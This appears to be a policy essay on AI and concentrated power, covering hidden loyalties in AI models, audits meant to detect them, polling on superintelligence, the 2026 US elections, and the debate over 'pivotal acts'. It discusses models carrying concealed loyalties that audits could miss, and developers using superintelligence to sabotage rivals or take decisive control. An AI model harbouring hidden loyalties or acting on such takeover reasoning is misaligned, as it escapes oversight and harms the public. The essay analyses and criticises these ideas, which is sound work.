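Rules for when AI should refuse orders would be hard to write. "Obey the law" gives little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each say the law is on their side. AI that refused too readily might also fail in a war, and a leader could cite each failure as a reason to remove the rules.

To find hidden loyalties, Forethought proposes "alignment audits", in which investigators check whether a model has concealed objectives. They would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and code, and the code's change history. Developers should also divide the work among separate teams and record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that others can tell whether anyone has altered it later. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty introduced before it was recorded.

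The audits in the White House Accord would probably miss a hidden loyalty, because the auditors take the designers' intentions as given. If one project is far ahead, outside auditors may also have no AI capable of examining its models, and the project's own AI could be disloyal too. If several projects are at about the same level, one company's AI could help check another's.

The risk of hidden loyalties is one reason to buy military AI from several suppliers. The suppliers would have to be independent of each other, including in the AI they use to develop their products. If five arms manufacturers all used the same company's AI to design their robots, all the robots could end up with the same hidden loyalty.

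Sharing access to AI would reduce any one group's advantage, but it could also help terrorists. Forethought would therefore set different access rules for different AI abilities. It would give the best hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and usually make strategic advice available to everyone, or at least to all political parties. It would let only a few people design weapons with AI, supervised by several branches of government. Anthropic followed part of this advice with Mythos, although it chose for itself which defenders got access.

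Contracts turned out to be weaker protection than Forethought had hoped. It expected terms of service to last because a government can't change them alone, but when Anthropic refused to change its terms in 2026, it lost the Pentagon as a customer. A law that applied to every supplier would be harder to escape, but the legislature would have to pass it before a leader had the votes or the machines to stop it.

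Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. It still expects the safeguards to help, because many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never work for years to create one. Most powerful people also have reason to support limits on all of them, since they don't know which of them would end up in a position to seize control.

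The danger of a coup can become an argument for concentrating power. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, far more than could have taken part in it. With advanced AI, a president could say that a company might have planted hidden loyalties in its models, so his office must control all such systems. The company's chief executive could withhold the best models from the president, saying that he planned to misuse them. Either claim might be true. In the Prometheus scenario, Reeves thinks he is keeping a dangerous technology away from the Pentagon.

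One way to judge such a request is to ask whether the person making it would also give up some power. A president who was worried about hidden loyalties could buy from competing companies, accept robots that refuse his own unlawful orders, and let Congress and the courts choose the auditors. If he asked for sole control instead, that would make a company's coup harder, but it would also make it easier for him to stage one himself. This test is harder to apply in a real emergency, when waiting for several people's approval might give a disloyal company time to act. Emergency powers could expire after a few days, but somebody other than the president would need the means to enforce the deadline.

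## What do publics say they want?

In a democracy, public opinion should count most in the early stages of a bid for decisive control, while the decisions are still about budgets, permits and laws. Pollsters asked Americans many questions about AI in 2025 and 2026, and asked people elsewhere fewer. No large published poll seems to have described such a bid and asked whether people would support it, so the evidence comes from questions about superintelligence, the race with China, who should be in charge, and concentrated power.

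### Should anyone build superintelligence?

The most detailed American survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. 64 percent said it should never be developed, or not until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, including 30 percent who said never. Only 16 percent were happy for companies to develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. 67 percent expected somebody to build it anyway.

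The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the questions where respondents had to choose between two policies are more informative.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
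|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The ban would have lasted until research proved such systems safe. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters prefer it, and an AI company that 21 percent do.

In September 2026, more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Someone who wanted only the guardrails might still have agreed. Resistance to superintelligence predates the alarming incidents of 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in which 63 percent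 of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

Most Americans therefore seem to oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but many fewer want to rule it out forever.

### Win the race or slow down?

When pollsters mention no trade-offs, Americans like the idea of leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on a survey of 2,000 people that spring. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found less enthusiasm and a large difference by age. Among people over 64, 56 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

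Support for developing AI quickly is much lower when it involves trade-offs. Gallup tested this for the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that wants to maintain American dominance in AGI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that gave 1,001 registered voters a similar choice. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll about the current pace of development by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

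| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | How important is it that the US leads in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat |
| Gallup | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules; 9% go fast |
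| Fox News | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully; 20% rapidly |
| Los Angeles Times | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast; 8% too slowly |

About 80 percent of the people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half thought the same about the government competing with China over AI, even though companies have spent years warning that America must beat China.

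*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China as a result. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, however, most voters supported keeping the lead and slowing China's AI development.

If 72 percent of Americans value leadership and 80 percent would keep the rules, at least 52 percent must do both, assuming the two polls describe the same population. People can want both without contradiction, and when pollsters made them choose, most chose caution.

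The answers in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) are harder to reconcile. In mid-September 2026, most of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed wanted AI development to slow down, but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country could do both if its lead were large enough to slow down and still stay ahead, as Amodei hopes. But only 12 percent of Americans in the Pew survey thought their country was ahead, while 36 percent thought China was, and a third weren't sure. If China is ahead, the United States can do both only if China slows down even more.

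A pollster could test whether support for slowing down depends on China by asking whether the United States should slow down if China agrees to, and then whether it should if China refuses. Losing a lead is also much less serious than being dominated, so a voter who accepts stricter rules in Change Research's question might answer differently if she thought China could then disable American nuclear weapons.

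### What experiments add

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly assigned groups different information, so they can attribute differences in the groups' answers to it. Very few of these experiments have dealt with AI rivalry. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early one in which Americans read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. GovAI concluded that people who want to convey the dangers of such a race have to explain the trade-offs between policies. That fits the later polls, in which answers change a lot when the question states a policy's drawback.

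*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports another experiment, in which one group read a scenario where their national security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike against a plausible existential threat. In that group, 38 percent authorised the strike. That is a lot of support for starting a war, but the scenario strongly favoured a strike, and most of the group still did not authorise it.

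The same people then estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI during the next hundred years. They gave a 19 percent chance of a robust pause in AI development by both countries, compared with 13 percent in the group that hadn't read the scenario. For inspections of each other's laboratories and data centres, the figures were 28 and 23 percent. The effect was only just statistically significant. These are also forecasts, so they don't show whether people wanted a pause or inspections.

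Neither experiment shows whether merely mentioning China makes people more willing to race. The 2023 YouGov poll worded the "better us than China" argument five ways, and most people rejected it each time, but the poll didn't ask half the sample a question that left China out.

### Companies or governments?

Most Americans want the government to set the rules for AI but doubt its ability to do so. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62 percent preferred safety standards led by the government and 24 percent preferred ones led by companies. In Fox News's December poll, 61 percent chose some part of government as the best overseer, with 26 percent choosing state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The technology industry was the most common single choice, at 28 percent. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63 percent of 1,005 registered voters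 surveyed in January lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

The low figure for the president matters because the White House would probably run any national bid for decisive control. Many Americans would apparently rather not let any one country decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies.

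The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave pollsters a real case to ask about. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the technology think tank ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Only 29 percent thought companies must give the military full access to their AI. Forty-seven percent considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29 percent considered it necessary for national security. Respondents were more divided on using emergency laws to force a company to comply, with 45 percent against and 35 percent in favour.

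Americans tend to support the government when companies want to write their own rules, but support a company when the Pentagon wants no limits. These views are consistent if people mainly object to anyone acting without constraints.

### Fear of concentrated power

In a Bryson Gillette poll that listed possible risks of superhuman AI, 65 percent of respondents said the concentration of power in whoever created it was a good reason not to develop it. Almost the same share said this about human extinction and about AI becoming impossible to control. The list may have suggested the concern to some respondents, but other polls also find suspicion of both companies and governments. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, in which at least 74 percent of Democrats,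 of Republicans and of independents said big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 76 percent were concerned that AI could allow unprecedented government surveillance of Americans.

But people may fear concentrated power mainly when someone else would hold it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 59 percent also thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Respondents were not asked whether they would object to their own country dominating the others.

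### China and other countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control people kept. Those who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive. The researchers were surprised that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because some of them wanted protection from an enemy's AI. Publics were not opposed to military AI in general, which suggests that a government could win support for many of the individual steps in a bid for decisive control.

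In a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, 85.3 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that the government should regulate AI, and about 6 percent disagreed. A 2022 poll cited for comparison found 82 percent support in the United States. The similarity may be misleading because the Chinese government already regulates AI. A Chinese respondent who disagrees is criticising official policy to a stranger, which carries a risk that an American respondent does not face.

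Chinese survey answers are probably much more reliable on subjects where the Party has no settled line, such as whether people expect AI to take their jobs, than on whether China should dominate or whether its leaders would abuse superintelligence. Researchers could get more honest answers by asking how many statements on a list people agree with, without asking which ones. Even accurate answers would be a weaker guide to policy than they are in America, because Chinese voters can't remove the government.

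### Weak priorities and interested sponsors

Poll results on data centres depend heavily on the answers offered. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49 percent opposed, with 30 percent neutral. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them without AI rules. When the alternative included guardrails, support for a ban fell to 38 percent.

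People can also hold an opinion without caring enough to vote on it. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in November, at 1 percent. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can usually ignore a view like that without losing votes, unless an opponent campaigns on it.

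Many of the polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the Bryson Gillette survey, and its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), highlights that only 5 percent support fast, unregulated development. A coalition of musicians, actors and writers paid for the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), and the poll also found strong support for protecting copyright. Even without falsifying anything, sponsors can choose the questions and publicise the results they like.

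Gallup's result is more convincing because its partner wants America to dominate, yet the public still chose safety rules by nearly nine to one. Fox News, Pew and AP-NORC had no obvious reason to favour a slowdown either. Their polls support the claim that Americans want caution, but they provide little evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, and most of the evidence on that question comes from campaigners.

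### Petitions, employees and a pope

Three days after publishing that summary, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories from well outside AI circles, including Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, two former national security officials. A ban would rule out an American bid as well as a Chinese one. The statement doesn't define buy-in, and a poll could show that people accept a project without showing that they have good reason to.

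In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies didn't depend on the activists, so they had little to lose by ignoring them and carried on with their work.

Employees have more leverage. Their objections affected at least one decision in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group opposed to strict AI regulation, amid massive pushback from employees. In July of that year, workers at AI companies also wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave his essay almost the same title two months later, though that doesn't prove they persuaded him.

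Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. As a letter of Catholic teaching, it could influence people who never read about AI policy. Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #27* (2026) complains that the pope treats AI as an important but normal technology and doesn't address superintelligence. He does deny that machines have a moral conscience or bear responsibility for what they do. A Catholic could reasonably conclude from this that an army of robots is dangerous because no robot would refuse an order out of conscience. The pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti, went further than the encyclical by signing the October statement.

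### The November 2026 elections

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the American elections of 3 November 2026. A Stanford law professor quoted by Mills saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that voted for restrictions. Democrats also took control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

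The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers suggest that the issue helped Democrats, but people who already planned to vote Democratic may also have adopted the party's view of data centres. Cygnal's 1 percent figure suggests that data centres were rarely the main reason for a vote.

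AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, although many had safe seats. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine.

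Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the most famous contest, a Democratic primary in the state in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". But NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent opposing him. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

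### When does opinion change policy?

The data centre votes are the clearest case of the public constraining AI policy. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Some of the measures were only symbolic, but others were binding and didn't need the agreement of a president or senator. Voters could also oppose data centres even if they cared more about inflation or health care, because they voted on data centres separately.

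Local votes can make a bid for decisive control slower and more expensive, but they can't easily stop it, because the developer needs only a few places to approve its data centres. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, told Newsweek that people in parts of the country still see data centres as a chance for economic development.

Public opinion has so far made little difference to federal oversight. In June 2026, 65 percent of likely voters wanted the government to require reviews of the most capable models, and 22 percent preferred voluntary reviews. That month's executive order made them voluntary. The White House Accord in September was also voluntary, and Trump refused to slow AI down although most Americans thought it was moving too fast. Americans could disapprove of his AI policy, as 67 percent did in the AP-NORC poll, and still base their votes on other issues.

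The new Congress may try to change this, but a bill needs both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Blocking a law is therefore much easier than passing one. That has sometimes helped the public, as when the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. A year later, only 16 percent of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

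If a bid for decisive control needed new legislation or a large budget from Congress, the public would have several chances to block it. But a company that already had enough computing power, or a president who could rely on existing law, would not need Congress to act. Opponents would then have to get Congress to pass a law to stop the bid, possibly during an intelligence explosion.

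## Can acting without consent be justified?

Voters and legislatures may be too slow to stop a dangerous AI project. People who favour a pivotal act therefore think whoever first builds safe, very powerful AI should use it, without waiting for permission, to stop everyone else from building the dangerous kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made the best-known case for acting without consent in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too, because AI chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods. He argued that if the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger until weaker ones caught up.

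Developers who each look fairly careful can be very dangerous together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 1 percent chance per year of causing human extinction. The chance that none of them does so in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance per year, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

One developer can't remove this danger just by being careful. Yudkowsky wrote that building a harmless AI would not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He gave burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, as an example of an act that would stop it. He said he didn't advocate this and meant it only as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He also doubted that a gentler act existed, since any AI strong enough to stop every other project would itself be dangerous.

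Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out such a task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that nearly everyone would almost certainly die otherwise. Someone who shares that belief may find the gamble reasonable, but a few people would be taking it on behalf of eight billion.

MIRI has since focused on persuading governments to halt the race. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that November MIRI researchers published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit training runs and track AI chips. This doesn't fully reverse MIRI's earlier position, because a pivotal act needs an AI that is both very powerful and safe, and MIRI doesn't expect anyone to learn how to build one in time. But any developer that trusts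 its own AI more than its rivals' and fears what theirs might do could still make the old argument.

### Critch's objections

After hearing the idea from dozens of people, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued against it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), published two months before *AGI Ruin*. He was considering a developer that planned to hack its competitors, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run automated media campaigns against them, or threaten to do such things.

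Critch argued that people who expect to attack other institutions will find it hard to cooperate with them in good faith, and that those institutions won't want to work with them either. Inside the project, members would know each other less well as it grew, and anyone who disagreed would look like a possible traitor. He later added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees willing to violate other people's property might one day steal the AI and use it against him. A team that gained such power would also feel pressure to use it quickly, before its competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

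Most of this harm comes from the intention, so it can happen even if the developer never builds the AI. Employees change jobs and talk, and competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their own safety and race harder.

One commenter thought the developer's intentions would hardly matter, because a safe AI would talk its owners out of a bad plan or into a good one. But competitors would be afraid long before the AI existed, and they would have little reason to trust the advice it gave its owners.

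Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. He denied that the first developer therefore had to attack the rest. He argued that a company would develop surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them and who could then help to regulate AI. He was even willing for humanity to develop weapons that destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI developers weren't the ones planning to build them.

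Events in 2026 partly support him. Several agencies took Mythos seriously once Anthropic showed officials what it could do, but when the government later restricted two of the company's models, it targeted only foreign users. Institutions can evidently respond to a demonstration, though not necessarily with the limits that safety researchers want.

A commenter identified what may be the main disagreement. People who favour pivotal acts have considered institutions and expect them to fail. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they have no way to persuade it.

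### An act or a process?

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Several states and companies would each carry out part of a large change, so no single actor would have to force it on the world. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different institutions would design the devices and install them in different countries.

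Yudkowsky replied under the post by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the devices would monitor every computer and what it would do to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. That is a fair criticism of the example, since a network that can disable computers anywhere gives great power to whoever controls it, however many countries helped build it. A commenter who works on hardware and software systems also worried that false alarms could lead the network to attack equipment in Russia or China.

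Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, liked the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to rule out pivotal acts. He expected that something sudden and local would be necessary, and thought there were already too few options. He also feared that many steps and participants would obscure a plan's flaws, and that committees would delay a good project until it was too late. In his view, even someone who saw only a 10 percent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should want people to discuss it openly and prepare.

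He preferred a less destructive example than burning GPUs, in which a developer would use AI to make fast-running emulations of human brains. The emulations would watch the world's AI projects and intervene only where necessary. A critic replied that making the emulations would probably require experimental data from real brains, so dangerous AI might arrive first.

Alignment researchers at DeepMind also disagreed with MIRI's framing. One wrote that most of the team thought it unlikely that a small group would need to change everything with a single action, and that they shared some of Critch's other concerns. Estimates also differed in the debate under Critch's post. Bensinger gave a 2 to 5 percent chance that, if humanity survived, a pivotal process would be the reason, while another participant gave roughly the same chance to a planned pivotal act.

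Suppose an act has a 30 percent chance of causing the extinction it is meant to prevent, while a process has a 50 percent chance of preventing extinction and otherwise does nothing. If the five developers each have a 5 percent yearly chance of causing extinction, relying on the process leaves a 46 percent risk over ten years, so the act is safer. If each has a 1 percent yearly chance, the process leaves a 20 percent risk and is safer. People with the same values could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how dangerous the other developers are.

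Who makes the estimate therefore matters. In "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how a harmful act becomes more likely when any one of several actors can carry it out alone. Suppose ten developers could each carry out an act that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. The most confident developer decides for everyone, even if all ten mean well. Requiring some of the others to agree would make that mistake much less likely, though it could also block a necessary act.

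### What would make such power legitimate?

Critch first wrote of "legitimate" regulatory efforts. A commenter objected that the word lumps together several complaints, such as that a plan won't work or that the authorities haven't approved it. Critch agreed and wrote about "consensual" actors instead. "Legitimate" is still a useful word if defined. Power is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Philosophers disagree about what gives them that reason.

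John Locke thought authority was legitimate if people consented to it. Few people have ever literally agreed to be governed, so modern versions of his view usually look for a fair procedure, such as an election or a vote in a legislature. Joseph Raz thought, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, identifies considerations that should get extra weight in policy on superintelligence, whichever view of legitimacy one starts from.

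Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican freedom, argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. For example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney applies republican ideas to security, arguing that people need protection both from anarchy and from a ruler nobody can restrain. A pivotal act would end a kind of anarchy among AI developers by giving one of them power over all the others.

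In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what Pettit's test means for a superintelligent AI that itself holds authority. An independent central bank is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. A formal right to overrule a superintelligence would mean little if nobody could use it in practice. Reforming the institution, the usual republican remedy, may not help if the problem is the gap in ability between the AI and humans. The same worry applies to people who control an obedient superintelligence.

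### Ten years without competitors

Imagine a company whose superintelligence is safe in the sense that it reliably does what the company wants. The company could block every other superintelligence project in the world for ten years, and promises to stop after that. No government has authorised the company to do this.

The company fails the test of consent. It cannot claim consent from polls in which most Americans oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, because people who want governments to forbid something have not agreed that one company may do it while forbidding everyone else.

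Blocking other AI projects without consent could still be justified by its results if those projects really were likely to kill everyone and the company interfered with nothing else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks AI might create superabundance and unprecedented freedom, but also warns about its political and economic risks. Much would depend on whether the company shared the benefits. It would be hard to check whether the block had been necessary, because nobody would see what the other projects would have done.

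A less drastic approach might get the same result. A commenter on Critch's first post suggested that a leading project with safe AI could make everyone more resilient by supplying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals reach agreements. If that worked, the good results of the block would no longer justify it.

The company fails Pettit's test however well it behaves, because nobody could stop it if it changed its mind. It would dominate people much less if it could only stop large training runs. But a superintelligence that can find and stop every rival project could probably do many other things to people.

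The answers change if somebody other than a company has the superintelligence.

| Holder | Who agreed? | Who benefits? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its owners | Whoever it chooses | Its government, if it acts early |
| National project | Officials; citizens indirectly | Its own citizens first | Courts and legislature, if they keep real power |
| Government elected to impose the block | That country's voters | Its own citizens first | The same voters, if it respects elections |
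| Alliance | Several countries' governments | Mainly its members | Any member the project can't run without |
| UN authority | Many governments | Possibly everyone | States that control essential parts of it |

An American national project would have the authority of American law, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. Even their agreement might not mean much, since they couldn't judge a project they knew little about. Katzke and Futerman expect that trying to protect such a project from spies would involve intense surveillance and heavy centralisation.

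An election fought over the block would give the government a clearer mandate, and voters could remove it before the ten years were over. But the power to remove it would protect voters only if the government couldn't use the superintelligence to ignore the result. *Liberty by Design*, an online book, argues that America should modernise its government and military to remain the dominant superpower, while strengthening the safeguards against abuse of that power. Those safeguards would help Americans much more than foreigners, who have no vote.

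A project shared by the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia would still represent only about 13 percent of the world's people. An alliance like the one Amodei once proposed would also exclude the countries most afraid of it. But the members of a shared project could restrain each other if none could run it alone.

The United Nations could get agreement from the most governments. Although many governments don't represent their people well, no other institution has a better claim to speak for the world. But each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a veto, and waiting for them all to agree could take too long to avert the danger.

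A UN authority with the only superintelligence might do worse on Pettit's test than a national project, because no power would remain outside it. Spreading the chips and access codes among several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed for atomic plants, would reduce that danger.

### An emergency

Bensinger answers the demand for consent by comparing the situation to a burning building, where the fire brigade puts out the fire before asking for everyone's opinion. He applied this argument only to preventing human extinction, not to every urgent problem. Others in the debate have added that if a pivotal act ever became necessary, it should be narrow and leave politics alone except where AI safety required a change.

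But a city sets up its fire brigade in advance, other people can usually see the fire, and the firefighters don't control the city afterwards. A developer carrying out a pivotal act would declare the emergency itself, choose the remedy and keep the AI system it used.

International law sets a stricter test for emergencies than the comparison with a fire suggests. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can plead necessity only if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea fails if the breach seriously harms another state's essential interests, or if the state helped to cause the situation. The rule doesn't apply to companies, but it is a good moral test for them too. A developer that spent years racing towards superintelligence would have trouble claiming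 that it hadn't helped to cause the emergency.

Constitutions have tried to make emergency power temporary. In the early Roman republic, a consul appointed a dictator for at most six months, usually after the Senate had asked for one. The person who got the power therefore wasn't normally the one who had decided there was an emergency. Sulla later became dictator without a time limit. He gave up the office, but only after killing hundreds of opponents and rewriting the constitution.

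Modern emergencies can last much longer than intended. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than 45 years. In South Africa, by contrast, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent of the members. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed that the required majority rise with each extension, so that eventually a minority could end the emergency.

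A similar rule could replace the ten-year block with one that lasted two months at a time. Each renewal would require a larger majority of an outside assembly than the last, and the block would lapse if the assembly did nothing. The assembly would need its own experts to tell it whether the danger remained, and a way to enforce the deadline, such as control over the electricity or codes that the system required.

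### Could the holder give power back?

A time limit creates another difficulty for people who want a pivotal act. Bensinger says an act that only delays disaster has failed, because the pause on dangerous AI has to last. If nobody had learned to build superintelligence safely by the tenth year, the original reason for the block would still apply. The company could then break its promise for that reason, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was sincere.

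"Giving power back" is also misleading, because nobody had this power before. The company could destroy the system and let others start again, or hand control to someone else. Destroying it would be dangerous if the problem remained unsolved, and a new holder would have to pass the same tests. The ten years would therefore have to produce either a safe way to build superintelligence or an institution that people had reason to trust with it.

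A ten-year promise would also have to hold through changes of leadership. Under an American president, the block would extend into at least three presidential terms, and a company's leaders can change even faster. If there were a 10 percent chance in each presidential term that the president would abuse the power, the chance of at least one abuse over three terms would be about 27 percent.

The promise might be more believable if several countries held codes that the system needed every month, or if outside experts had checked that the AI was instructed to stop enforcing the block on a fixed date. But a holder with superintelligence might get around the codes or build a second system without the end date. Like inspections, such limits are most likely to work if other countries impose them before the superintelligence exists.

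A developer that expects to need decisive control in an emergency can ask now for outsiders to hold the access codes, for a body to declare the emergency, and for a date when the developer's authority would end. If it never asks, a later claim that it had no time to seek consent will be hard to believe.
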